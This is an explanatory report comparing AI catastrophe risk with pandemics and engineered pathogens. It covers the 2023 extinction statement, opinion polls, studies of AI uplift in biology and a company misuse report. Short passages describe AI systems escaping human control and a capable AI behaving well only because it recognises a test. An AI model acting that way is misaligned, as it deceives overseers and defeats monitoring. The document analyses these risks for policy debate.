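# Comparing AI catastrophe to pandemics, lab leaks and engineered pathogens

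## What is being compared, and how such comparisons work

Comparisons between artificial intelligence and infectious disease became common after COVID-19. They are used both by people who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and by people who think the warnings are overblown. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others have likened building powerful AI models to risky experiments on viruses, or an AI system that escapes its test environment to a germ that escapes a laboratory. The claims behind these comparisons differ, and judging them takes a little biology and some understanding of how analogies support conclusions.

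### Pandemics, pathogens and laboratories

Scientists have no agreed definition of a pandemic, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*. The classical definition, which *The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments* takes from the *Dictionary of Epidemiology*, is an epidemic that crosses international borders over a very wide area and usually affects a large number of people. "Epidemic" has a clearer mathematical basis. R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects before anything slows the spread. When R0 is well above one, outbreaks in simple models that allow for chance tend either to die out after a few cases or to grow very large, with little in between, and the large ones count as epidemics. "Pandemic" has no such dividing line. *Pandemic COVID-19 Joins History’s Pandemic Legion* describes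 it as a popular term that has been in use since the mid-1600s and was never scientific.

Governments wanted a firmer definition after COVID-19, so in 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the treaty on the international spread of disease, to add a "pandemic emergency" category. An outbreak must meet all four of the conditions in the World Health Organization's (WHO's) *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The disease must spread widely to and within several countries, exceed the capacity of their health systems, cause substantial social or economic disruption, and require rapid, coordinated international action. A high risk of the first three is enough, so WHO need not wait for the damage to occur. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations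 (2005)*). Someone who compares AI to a pandemic may mean either the dictionary definition, which is mostly about spread, or the treaty's, which adds social or economic disruption and strain on health systems.

A pathogen is an organism or other agent that causes disease, and an engineered pathogen is one that people have altered or built. Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, means any experiment that gives an organism a new trait or strengthens an existing one. Most such work is harmless and routine. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* traces the term to policy disputes rather than to laboratory science. Those disputes concern the small share of this work that could make a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible. In 2012, for example, two teams reported modifying H5N1 bird flu to spread between ferrets through the air. Defenders say these experiments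 help countries prepare for pandemics, while critics fear that an accident could start one.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) narrows the term "gain-of-function research" for federal funding. It defines "dangerous" gain-of-function research as work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and that could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a changed range of hosts and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. This definition is based on what an experiment might produce, whereas earlier US rules relied on lists.

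Containment is the set of measures that keep a hazard inside the place where people study it. The US laboratory manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, divides these into working practices, safety equipment and building features, which laboratories apply at four increasingly strict biosafety levels. A lab leak is an accidental escape past those barriers. Some people believe one started COVID-19, though most scientists still favour a natural origin. Biologists distinguish biosafety, which guards against accidents, from biosecurity, which guards against theft, misuse and deliberate release.

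### What AI catastrophe means

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to the work of building them. In this report, an "AI catastrophe" means harm from such systems on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse, up to human extinction.

People who worry about AI catastrophe describe several ways it could happen. One is deliberate misuse, in which someone uses a model to attack computer networks or design a weapon. Another is an accident, in which a system with real responsibilities, such as balancing an electricity grid, fails in a way nobody intended. The most disputed is loss of human control, in which AI systems pursue goals their operators did not choose and the operators cannot stop or correct them. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, names versions of all three, including runaway automation, autonomous agents that are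 not aligned with human aims, and the use of AI for biological or cyber attack.

Misuse and accidents have obvious counterparts in biosecurity and biosafety. Loss of control fits less well, because the worry is that an advanced AI system might plan ways around attempts to contain it. A virus outside the laboratory is also beyond anyone's control, but it cannot plan to evade a quarantine.

### How an argument by analogy works

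An argument by analogy uses something familiar, the source, to draw a conclusion about something less familiar, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. In the comparisons that follow, the source is a disease, a laboratory or a public-health system, and the target is AI. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and nobody has found a general rule for telling good analogies from bad ones.

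Counting resemblances is not enough to judge an analogy. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too. Some resemblances even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Mars is frozen too, but cold makes life harder. The Antarctic microbes are therefore a better argument for life on the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than on the colder Mars of today, even though Antarctica resembles today's Mars more closely.

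Surface differences do not invalidate an analogy. In *Analogy* (2025), the psychologist Dedre Gentner defines the term as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The comparison between a virus and a language model therefore does not fail merely because only the virus has a genome.

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two tests for analogies that suit the disease comparisons well. First, the source must show a clear connection between the features the two cases share and the feature being inferred in the target. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, so the two cases must have no critical difference, meaning a difference in something the connection needs. For example, physicists learned a good deal about heat by treating it as a flowing fluid, but then discovered that heat is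 not conserved. Because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow, the philosopher Mary Hesse held that the analogy was no longer acceptable.

How close the match has to be also depends on what the analogy is for. Darwin wrote that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", which was enough to make the hypothesis worth testing. A comparison with pandemics might likewise be strong enough to justify looking into AI risk but far too weak to justify a law.

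### An example: monitor early

Public-health advice is to monitor for pathogens early because they spread before anyone notices them. The same reasoning is an argument for monitoring AI models' behavior and users before any disaster happens.

| | Source: a new pathogen | Target: a harmful AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed match | It infects people before doctors recognise an outbreak | It reaches many users or machines before its developer sees the harm |
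| Why early monitoring helps | Early cases leave signs, and stopping one case prevents later ones | Unsettled: this is what the argument has to show |
| Conclusion | Build surveillance before the outbreak | Build monitoring before the disaster |

The argument depends on the middle row. In the Health Regulations, surveillance means continuously collecting and analysing health data and passing on the results in time for somebody to respond. The data do not have to be complete. *Updated Surveillance Metrics and History of the COVID-19 Pandemic (2020-2023)* says that surveillance data may miss cases but are still the best proxy for following spread in near real time. A hospital that sees ten unusual pneumonia cases can suspect an outbreak without having found the other ninety. The advice works only if there is time between the first recognisable sign and the point when the spread can no longer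 be stopped, and if something useful can be done in that time.

With AI, there might be no gap between the first sign and the catastrophe. A thief who copies a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, has the whole model at once, and the first misuse of it could be the catastrophe. Or there might be a gap, but one that is too short. Makrehchi asserts, without a measurement, that AI safety incidents can now spread around the world in hours rather than years. If this is even roughly right, weekly reports would be of little use.

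The signs might also mislead. Pathogens can become harder to detect, and the U.S. Government policy lists the ability to evade detection among its seven dangerous outcomes. But a sufficiently capable AI system might behave well because it has recognised a test, which a virus cannot do. Monitoring that relied on the system's behaviour would then be falsely reassuring.

AI can be easier to monitor than a disease. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log every request, while no health ministry can record every infection. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy that the company cannot monitor. The argument for early monitoring is therefore much stronger for models that companies run themselves than for models that people download.

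### Four jobs for one comparison

People usually compare AI with disease to rank, explain, predict or prescribe. Each purpose requires the two to be alike in different ways, and people can easily switch between purposes without noticing.

To rank AI with pandemics is to say that it is as serious as a pandemic. This requires only that the possible harms be similar in size and, if the ranking is meant to guide spending, in likelihood. The mechanisms can be entirely different. Makrehchi ranks AI in a similar way when he likens it to nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics. But he doubts that the same policies would suit AI, because it spreads far more easily than nuclear technology and controls modelled on arms treaties may be too slow for it.

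When people use the comparison to explain a mechanism, they are claiming that AI behaves like a pathogen. Whether that is true depends on details such as whether a system copies itself, what carries the copies from one machine to another, and what stops them. It doesn't depend on severity, since even the common cold is contagious.

A comparison used as a prediction places AI at a stage in a known sequence of events, most often the weeks before COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals. The two cases must then match in the order and pace of events. Hindsight makes this match harder to judge, because the early days of a pandemic can look much like those of a forgotten outbreak. In the outbreak models described earlier, a pathogen with R0 well above one can still die out after a handful of cases. A resemblance to the start of COVID-19 is therefore weak evidence that AI will follow the same course, unless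 something else distinguishes its situation from the start of an outbreak that died out.

Prescribing policy is the most demanding use of the comparison. Recommending the policies that worked for disease assumes that they did work, that their benefits outweighed their harms, and that whatever made them work has a counterpart in AI. Quarantine, for example, works on people because an infected person is in one place, but a copied file can be in thousands of places at once.

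The choice of source can sway policy even when nobody has checked any of this. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, the 1965 argument within Lyndon Johnson's administration over what to do about Vietnam centred on the choice between historical analogies. There is also some experimental evidence, cited by the AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas in *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors for AI in policy debates published by the Institute for Law & AI. In a 2011 study, participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health-style measures. A majority of the virus group still preferred law and order, but it was a smaller majority.

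Maas catalogues 55 analogies for AI, including nuclear weapons, pollutants and toxins. Pandemics and pathogens have no entry, though he does not claim that the list is complete. He does not pick a best metaphor, but suggests asking of each one which features it emphasizes and which it hides, what other comparison would fit the same features, and which existing institution it would put in charge. The last question matters for disease comparisons because a country that sees AI as a public-health problem may assign it to health experts who know little about software.

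### When the link is literal

All four jobs depend on a resemblance between the things compared. A separate claim is that AI could help cause an actual pandemic by helping someone design, make or spread a pathogen. This claim is about cause and effect, so whether it is true doesn't depend on how closely AI resembles disease. The evidence for it comes from studying what models enable people to do in biology.

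The two are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary, and a phrase such as "AI pandemic risk" can mean either. The U.S. Government policy concerns the literal link. It does not prohibit purely computational biology, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. Its rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make such a design in the laboratory, if the work would count as dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy also directs the White House science office to convene a group of agencies to follow developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that this stops well short of a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects.

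## The 2023 statement that set AI beside pandemics and nuclear war

The best-known comparison between AI and pandemics is a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety published it on 30 May 2023, with the signatures of several hundred researchers, executives and public figures. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

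### A sentence written to collect signatures

The idea for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* came from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor now at the University of Montreal. Krueger later told Canadian MPs that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was a taboo topic, and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to "open up discussion" of the most severe risks and to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously.

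An earlier letter had shown how hard it is to get people to agree on a remedy as well as on the danger. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

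The new statement proposed no remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted a text that could unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and about what to do. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," he told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, because a long list "dilutes the message". The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed.

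The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. So did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did Meta's executives. The list also included Bill Gates, a former president of Estonia, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Roose counted more than 350 signatories on the day of release, and Time's *Dan Hendrycks* later put the number above 500.

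In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks used pandemics to argue for acting early and nuclear war to argue that joint action can work. Neither argument depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone. He said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", and that it was not too early to build institutions so that AI would not catch the world off guard in the same way. He cited nuclear war as a danger that countries had cooperated to reduce.

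In an email to CBS that Bova describes in Entrepreneur, Hendrycks also listed AI-made bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics among the ways AI could do large-scale harm.

The sentence does not mention climate change, although climate scientists signed it. Readers of *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the omission at once. One thought many people would have refused to put AI on a par with climate change. Another thought including it would have drawn attacks from the American left for belittling climate change and from the right for sounding like climate activists. These were guesses by outsiders, but they fit Hendrycks's stated aim of keeping the coalition wide.

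### What "alongside" commits anyone to

Read literally, the sentence commits its signatories to little. They agree that there is some risk of extinction from AI and that reducing it should be "a" global priority, alongside at least two others. They give no probability or date, and they do not say how extinction would happen. They describe pandemics and nuclear war as "societal-scale" risks, a much broader class than extinction risks, without saying that either could cause extinction.

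Some news coverage made the claim stronger. Fortune's headline on a report by Bove (2023) described a "risk of extinction" that was "on par with pandemics and nuclear warfare". Roose's opening line in the New York Times described a societal risk "on a par with" the two. ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* stayed closer to the statement's text, with "a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war". The "on par" wording sounds like a claim about how likely or how bad the risk is, while the "priority" wording is about where governments should put effort, and a government can reasonably put effort into two dangers of very different sizes.

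The Center shares the blame with the press. Its own release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is about as strong as Fortune's headline and leaves out pandemics.

At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, misread the sentence in the opposite direction and was surprised by the coverage. Two days later, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he doesn't think AI could cause human extinction. He thinks it poses "a similar risk to pandemics and nuclear war", one worth taking seriously without panic, and he had read the statement to mean that. "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction,'" he added.

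The statement's brevity made it easy for everyone to sign, but Schneier's case shows that it also let people sign while believing different things. The number of signatures is therefore only an upper limit on how many signatories believed in the extinction risk. How many others read it as Schneier did is unknown. Krueger wanted the risk to be more than one item on a list of priorities, and in 2026 he took a position in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that his own sentence had left out.

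### Can a pandemic and an extinction share a ranking?

COVID-19 is an odd reference point for a claim about extinction, because it killed millions of people but never threatened to kill everyone. Yet in May 2023 it was what most readers would have pictured on seeing the word "pandemics". A person who thinks of AI as another COVID-19 is thinking of something terrible that societies survive, learn from and prepare for better next time, which extinction would not allow. The comparison therefore fits Hendrycks's point about being caught unprepared but undermines the word "extinction", which may be part of why Schneier passed over that word. An engineered pathogen much deadlier than the COVID-19 virus would be a closer match, but the statement does not single one out.

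The ranking can still make sense if likelihood makes up for the difference in size. Extinction today would kill about eight billion people. A one-in-a-thousand chance of that equals eight million deaths on average, about as many as in a severe pandemic. A one-in-a-hundred chance equals 80 million. At one in a million, the figure falls to 8,000, and AI would not belong on the list. People who also count the loss of all future generations would rank extinction much higher at any of these odds.

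So the ranking depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. Historians can count past pandemics to work out roughly how often they occur, but human extinction has never happened, so the estimates are judgements, and they vary widely. Rethink Priorities, a research group that polls the public on AI, cited several in 2023. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2% and the philosopher Will MacAskill 3%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, gave more than 90%. The median in a survey of AI researchers was around 5 to 10%. On the arithmetic above, even 2% would put AI beside a severe pandemic. The main dispute is with people who think the figure is thousands of times smaller, or that a number is meaningless here.

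Ranking the hazards requires estimates for each one, made by the same people using the same standard. The philosopher Toby Ord published such estimates in 2020 for AI, engineered pandemics, natural pandemics and nuclear war. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected another set in 2022 from subject experts and from superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. Both sets are now dated because they predate GPT-4.

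Ranking high may also mean less than it seems to. When Schneier signed, he thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as it does on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". A commenter under the Forum announcement found the comparison worrying for the same reason, because if governments neglect pandemics and nuclear war, treating AI the same way would mean neglecting it just as much.

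### What the public makes of it

Most Americans shown the statement in polls agree with it, but few people pick AI when asked to choose the most likely causes of human extinction.

In the most recent of these polls, Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), respondents listed, without prompting, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. Only 9% would name AI, about the same as natural disasters. Answers to an open question like this partly reflect what comes to mind, so the recent experience of COVID-19 may have raised the figure for pandemics.

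Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the statement itself on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after its release. The researchers showed it to 2,407 adults from an online panel and adjusted the results to match the national population. They estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When they asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% against. An AI Policy Institute poll of voters used almost the same wording and found 70% agreement.

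The researchers warned that agreement with the statement might not translate into support for any particular policy. In the same June poll, an estimated 68% of adults worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

Two months earlier, the group had asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. According to Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and about 4% AI, which came last among the five named threats.

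| Poll | Question | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, published October 2024 | Three likeliest causes of extinction, unprompted | 9% | 37% | 42% |
| United States, April 2023 | Single likeliest cause, from a list | 4% | 8% | 42% |

These answers are consistent with the 59%. A person can agree that AI belongs "alongside" other priorities and still rank it last. The single-choice question also doesn't show second choices, so some people who chose nuclear war might have put AI second.

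The percentages people give for extinction are less reliable. In April an estimated 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June the researchers asked for a number instead, and the median answer was a 15% chance by 2100. Worry about AI barely changed between the two polls, so the form of the question probably explains most of the jump. The average answer in June was 26%, but the most common was around 1%, so reporting only the average would give a misleading picture of Americans' views.

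The comparison put some people off. Naming familiar dangers gives readers a sense of scale, but it also reminds them of what they already fear more. When researchers asked people who disagreed with the statement why, the most common theme was that other problems mattered more, and many of them mentioned pandemics or nuclear war directly. One found it a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war.

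### The case against the statement

Critics replied within hours. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. Pandemics and nuclear war were urgent, they wrote, because the world was still in a pandemic and Russia's aggression in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They concluded that more immediate harms from AI should come first.

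Critics are right that pandemics and nuclear war have precedents and AI extinction does not. Viruses have killed millions, and atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945. But neither has come close to killing everyone, so these precedents are a reason to take both seriously as disasters and provide little evidence about extinction. Critics can fairly ask how AI would cause extinction, since anyone can explain how a virus or a bomb kills. Roose noted that people who fear AI "sometimes stop short of explaining" how it would cause disruption on such a scale, and *Existential Risk?*, a letter published by deeplearning.ai the following week, called for a conversation about realistic risks instead.

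Urgency is harder to judge, because it depends on how long prevention takes as well as how soon the danger arrives. A danger ten years away is urgent if the institutions to handle it take ten years to build, as Hendrycks argued from COVID-19. People also disagree about when the danger will arrive. Krueger told the Canadian MPs that, if nothing changes, superintelligent AI (systems much smarter than people at everything) is about five years away. The statement passes the critics' test of urgency if he is right, but not if their own guess from 2023 was right.

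Other critics distrusted the signatories because some of the most prominent were building the technology they warned about. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the statement was a marketing ploy, and Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* suggested it was hype. A warning that a product could end the world implies that the product is powerful. It might also encourage regulation that large companies can afford but small rivals cannot. Altman had recently backed government licences for the makers of the largest models.

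This is a good reason to discount the executives' signatures, but a much weaker reason to discount Hinton's, given that he had left Google to speak freely, or those of the many academics with no AI company to promote. A commenter on the Forum replied that professors can gain too, because a distant catastrophe lets them sign a statement without changing anything about their own work. That may be true of some of them, but a motive for saying something is not evidence that it is false. Meta also counts against the marketing theory, since it had AI to promote but its leaders did not sign.

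The comparison with pandemics fails in one respect, because nobody makes a living by releasing ever more infectious viruses to the public. Several signatories of the 2023 statement could have reduced the danger from AI by slowing down their own companies, but the statement did not ask them to do so.

The most common complaint was that talk of extinction crowds out harms that AI is already causing. Schneier, despite having signed the statement, quoted Lazar and colleagues with approval. They wrote that existing systems already do concentrated harm, will worsen inequality, and can help governments and companies undermine freedom. The Center for AI Safety denied that people have to choose between the two concerns. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published a week after the statement, listed misinformation, bias and cyberattacks as risks that also need attention. It also said that making developers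 legally liable for what their systems do would address both kinds of harm.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes one version of the complaint, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. This argument requires the talk to cause the investment. The paper offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in investment, it would still have to take attention away from present harms for the argument to hold. The paper does grant that executives could cause a distraction by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

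Hoes and Gilardi tested whether individuals' attention works this way by exposing participants to stories about existential risk from AI and then measuring their concerns. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that participants became more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about current harms. This is evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and that more worry about extinction leaves less for everything else.

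Governments and funders do have to divide limited money and legislative time. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in the same review, argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented social and environmental harms out of view, and an experiment on individuals cannot rule that out. The effect of the 2023 statement on governments is hard to isolate. The Center pointed to a tweet from Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, saying that his government was looking at the issue "very carefully", and to a White House research plan that mentioned existential risk. But on the day the statement came out, Lazar and colleagues were already writing that extinction risk had gone mainstream, citing a White House strategy document as an example.

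## Where AI risk and pandemic risk are the same risk

To test parts of the claim that AI could help someone cause a pandemic, researchers can measure what people manage to do in biology with and without AI. Writers often compare AI catastrophe to a pandemic and then make this literal claim within a few lines, so evidence for one can look like evidence for the other.

### How a comparison becomes a cause

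Bill Gates linked pandemic risk to AI in his annual letter of January 2026, which Pringle (2026), *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*, quotes at length. Gates had warned in 2015 that the world was not ready for a pandemic, and he wrote in the letter that proper preparation would have greatly reduced the suffering from COVID-19. He added that "an even greater risk" today than a natural pandemic is that a non-government group will use open-source AI to design a biological weapon.

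The point about COVID-19 is a good reason to prepare for outbreaks of any origin, but it isn't evidence that AI would help such a group, because you can't infer from a virus's death toll how much software adds to a terrorist's abilities. "Greater" is also ambiguous, since it could mean more likely, deadlier or some combination of the two. Fortune's headline then turned the causal claim back into a comparison, calling AI a bioterrorism weapon "akin to the COVID pandemic".

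In July 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that almost every AI leader its journalists ask in private names the same worst fear: "a killer pathogen, spreading too silently, widely and quickly to stop". That description doesn't mention AI. The article calls the scenario plausible but not likely. It cites a survey of 272 researchers, who put a 12% chance on AI's dangerous capabilities producing a catastrophe by 2030, and also 12% on AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. The survey counted anything that killed more than a million people or did more than $100 billion in damage, which could include a cyberattack that killed nobody, so neither figure is an estimate of the chance of a killer pathogen.

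The claim that AI could help someone cause a pandemic, unlike an analogy between the two risks, needs evidence that people with AI get further than similar people without it. Researchers call this difference "uplift". Anthropic argues that uplift should be measured against what people can do with the internet, since anyone planning an attack already has that.

Even if AI clearly increased an attacker's knowledge, that would be only part of the case that it raises pandemic risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain from a person's intention to an idea, then to a physical agent, and finally to the agent's release. An attack fails if any link fails, so help with one link matters little if the attacker is stuck at another.

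### What the experiments found

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the early evidence in December 2024 and found it "nascent, often speculative in nature", or weak in method. One of the first studies reported that chatbots could make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but it did not compare chatbots with the internet. When later studies made that comparison, the chatbots' advantage largely disappeared. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares review the same studies and two from 2026 with very different results.

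| Study | Who took part | People with AI compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024, written attack plans | 45 people with varied expertise | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024, written tasks | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | At most a mild gain, not significant |
| Laboratory trial, February 2026 | 153 novices | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Computer-based biology tasks, 2026 | Novices | 4.16 times as accurate |

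The laboratory trial is the most informative of these, because its participants had to do physical work at a bench. The researchers randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, but if the groups were about equal in size, the result was four people against five, and a difference of one person is too small to show that AI is a hindrance.

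The researchers also made an estimate after the fact, using more of the data. It put success on a typical task at about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI cutting novices' success by about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. The trial is good evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out an uplift large enough to worry about.

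AI seems to help novices much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing experiments and find hard to write down. Test scores can therefore mislead. The best model scored 43.8% on one set of specialised virology questions, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own fields, but a model that answers well may still be unable to get a beginner through an experiment. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis that disputes this reading, calling the tacit-knowledge barrier overstated and the trials too reassuring.

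No published laboratory trial appears to have tested 2026 models or people with some training in biology, who could ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Fable 5 model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, Hindustan Times reported. But Chan and colleagues found no published study of a new AI-designed human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. Researchers have used AI to design working viruses, but those infect bacteria.

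Experiments on ability don't measure motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and related fields every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told the magazine that most people don't want to do terrorism. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replies in effect that people who want to commit murder have so far lacked the skills for such attacks, and that AI could give them those skills.

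A hypothetical calculation illustrates his argument. Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials for such an attack. Suppose one person in a million would carry one out if able to. The expected number of attackers among the 30,000 is 0.03, which fits the historical record well enough. If AI gave 30 million people the same ability, the expected number would be 30. So the rarity of attacks by trained biologists is only limited reassurance. But the calculation assumes that AI can supply everything an attacker needs, including materials and bench skills, and the laboratory trial is the best reason so far to doubt that.

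Developers have to decide what to do while the evidence is unsettled. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic describing the stronger safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model as "precautionary and provisional". The company could no longer show that the model was safe. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it is easy to misreport as a finding that the model was dangerous, which the company had not shown.

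### Anthropic's misuse report

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added evidence from actual use to the earlier evidence from tests. It described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish evidence of this kind. It banned the accounts and withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

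The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic wrote in its report, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It also did not take the cases as evidence that Claude was contributing to any imminent threat. In one case, it judged that an older, weaker model had given mainly clerical help. Two of the five cases concerned venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person and so could not cause a pandemic. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

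Some of the coverage was less careful. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had reviewed the report before its release, made nearly as strong a claim in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, telling Volz that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly ran the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world support for the fear that bad actors were covertly seeking AI's help.

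Other biologists and biosecurity scholars were unconvinced or divided. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky pathogen research, collected their comments from the press in an essay in which he openly takes a side. Kristian Andersen regarded the work as basic research and worried that a company could shut science down on its own judgement. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence, said nobody could tell from the report whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist, thought scientists could have done everything in the cases without AI, but that AI put such work within reach of more people. Kevin Esvelt of MIT saw no sign of an imminent attack but was very worried about the combination of better AI, fragile drug supply chains and falling trust in public health.

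Wain-Hobson himself objects that the users hid who they were, which honest scientists have no need to do. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in the regions they worked from, so anyone there has to conceal their location to use it. But the company also reports attempts to obscure the purpose of the research, which the regional rules do not explain.

Anthropic is the only source for all of this, and it withheld the details, so outsiders will find its account nearly impossible to check. The cases are decent evidence that scientists in places the company distrusts want its models for research with military uses. With no comparison group, though, they are weak evidence of uplift, and Eloit's question about what AI added is still unanswered.

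### One budget for two dangers

The 2023 statement places AI risk alongside pandemics as a priority, but the two risks also overlap, because AI could help someone start a pandemic. A government that adds them together as separate items counts the shared part twice. Spending on early outbreak detection also reduces some of the risk from AI.

British ministers have begun to spend on that basis. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report, published in July, had already cited COVID-19 as a reason to invest before the next biological emergency. In October the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to the announcement, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the lab will be an independent non-profit and will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and develop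 vaccines and treatments faster. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, though mostly as credits and access to their own models, which cost them less than the same sum in cash. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge.

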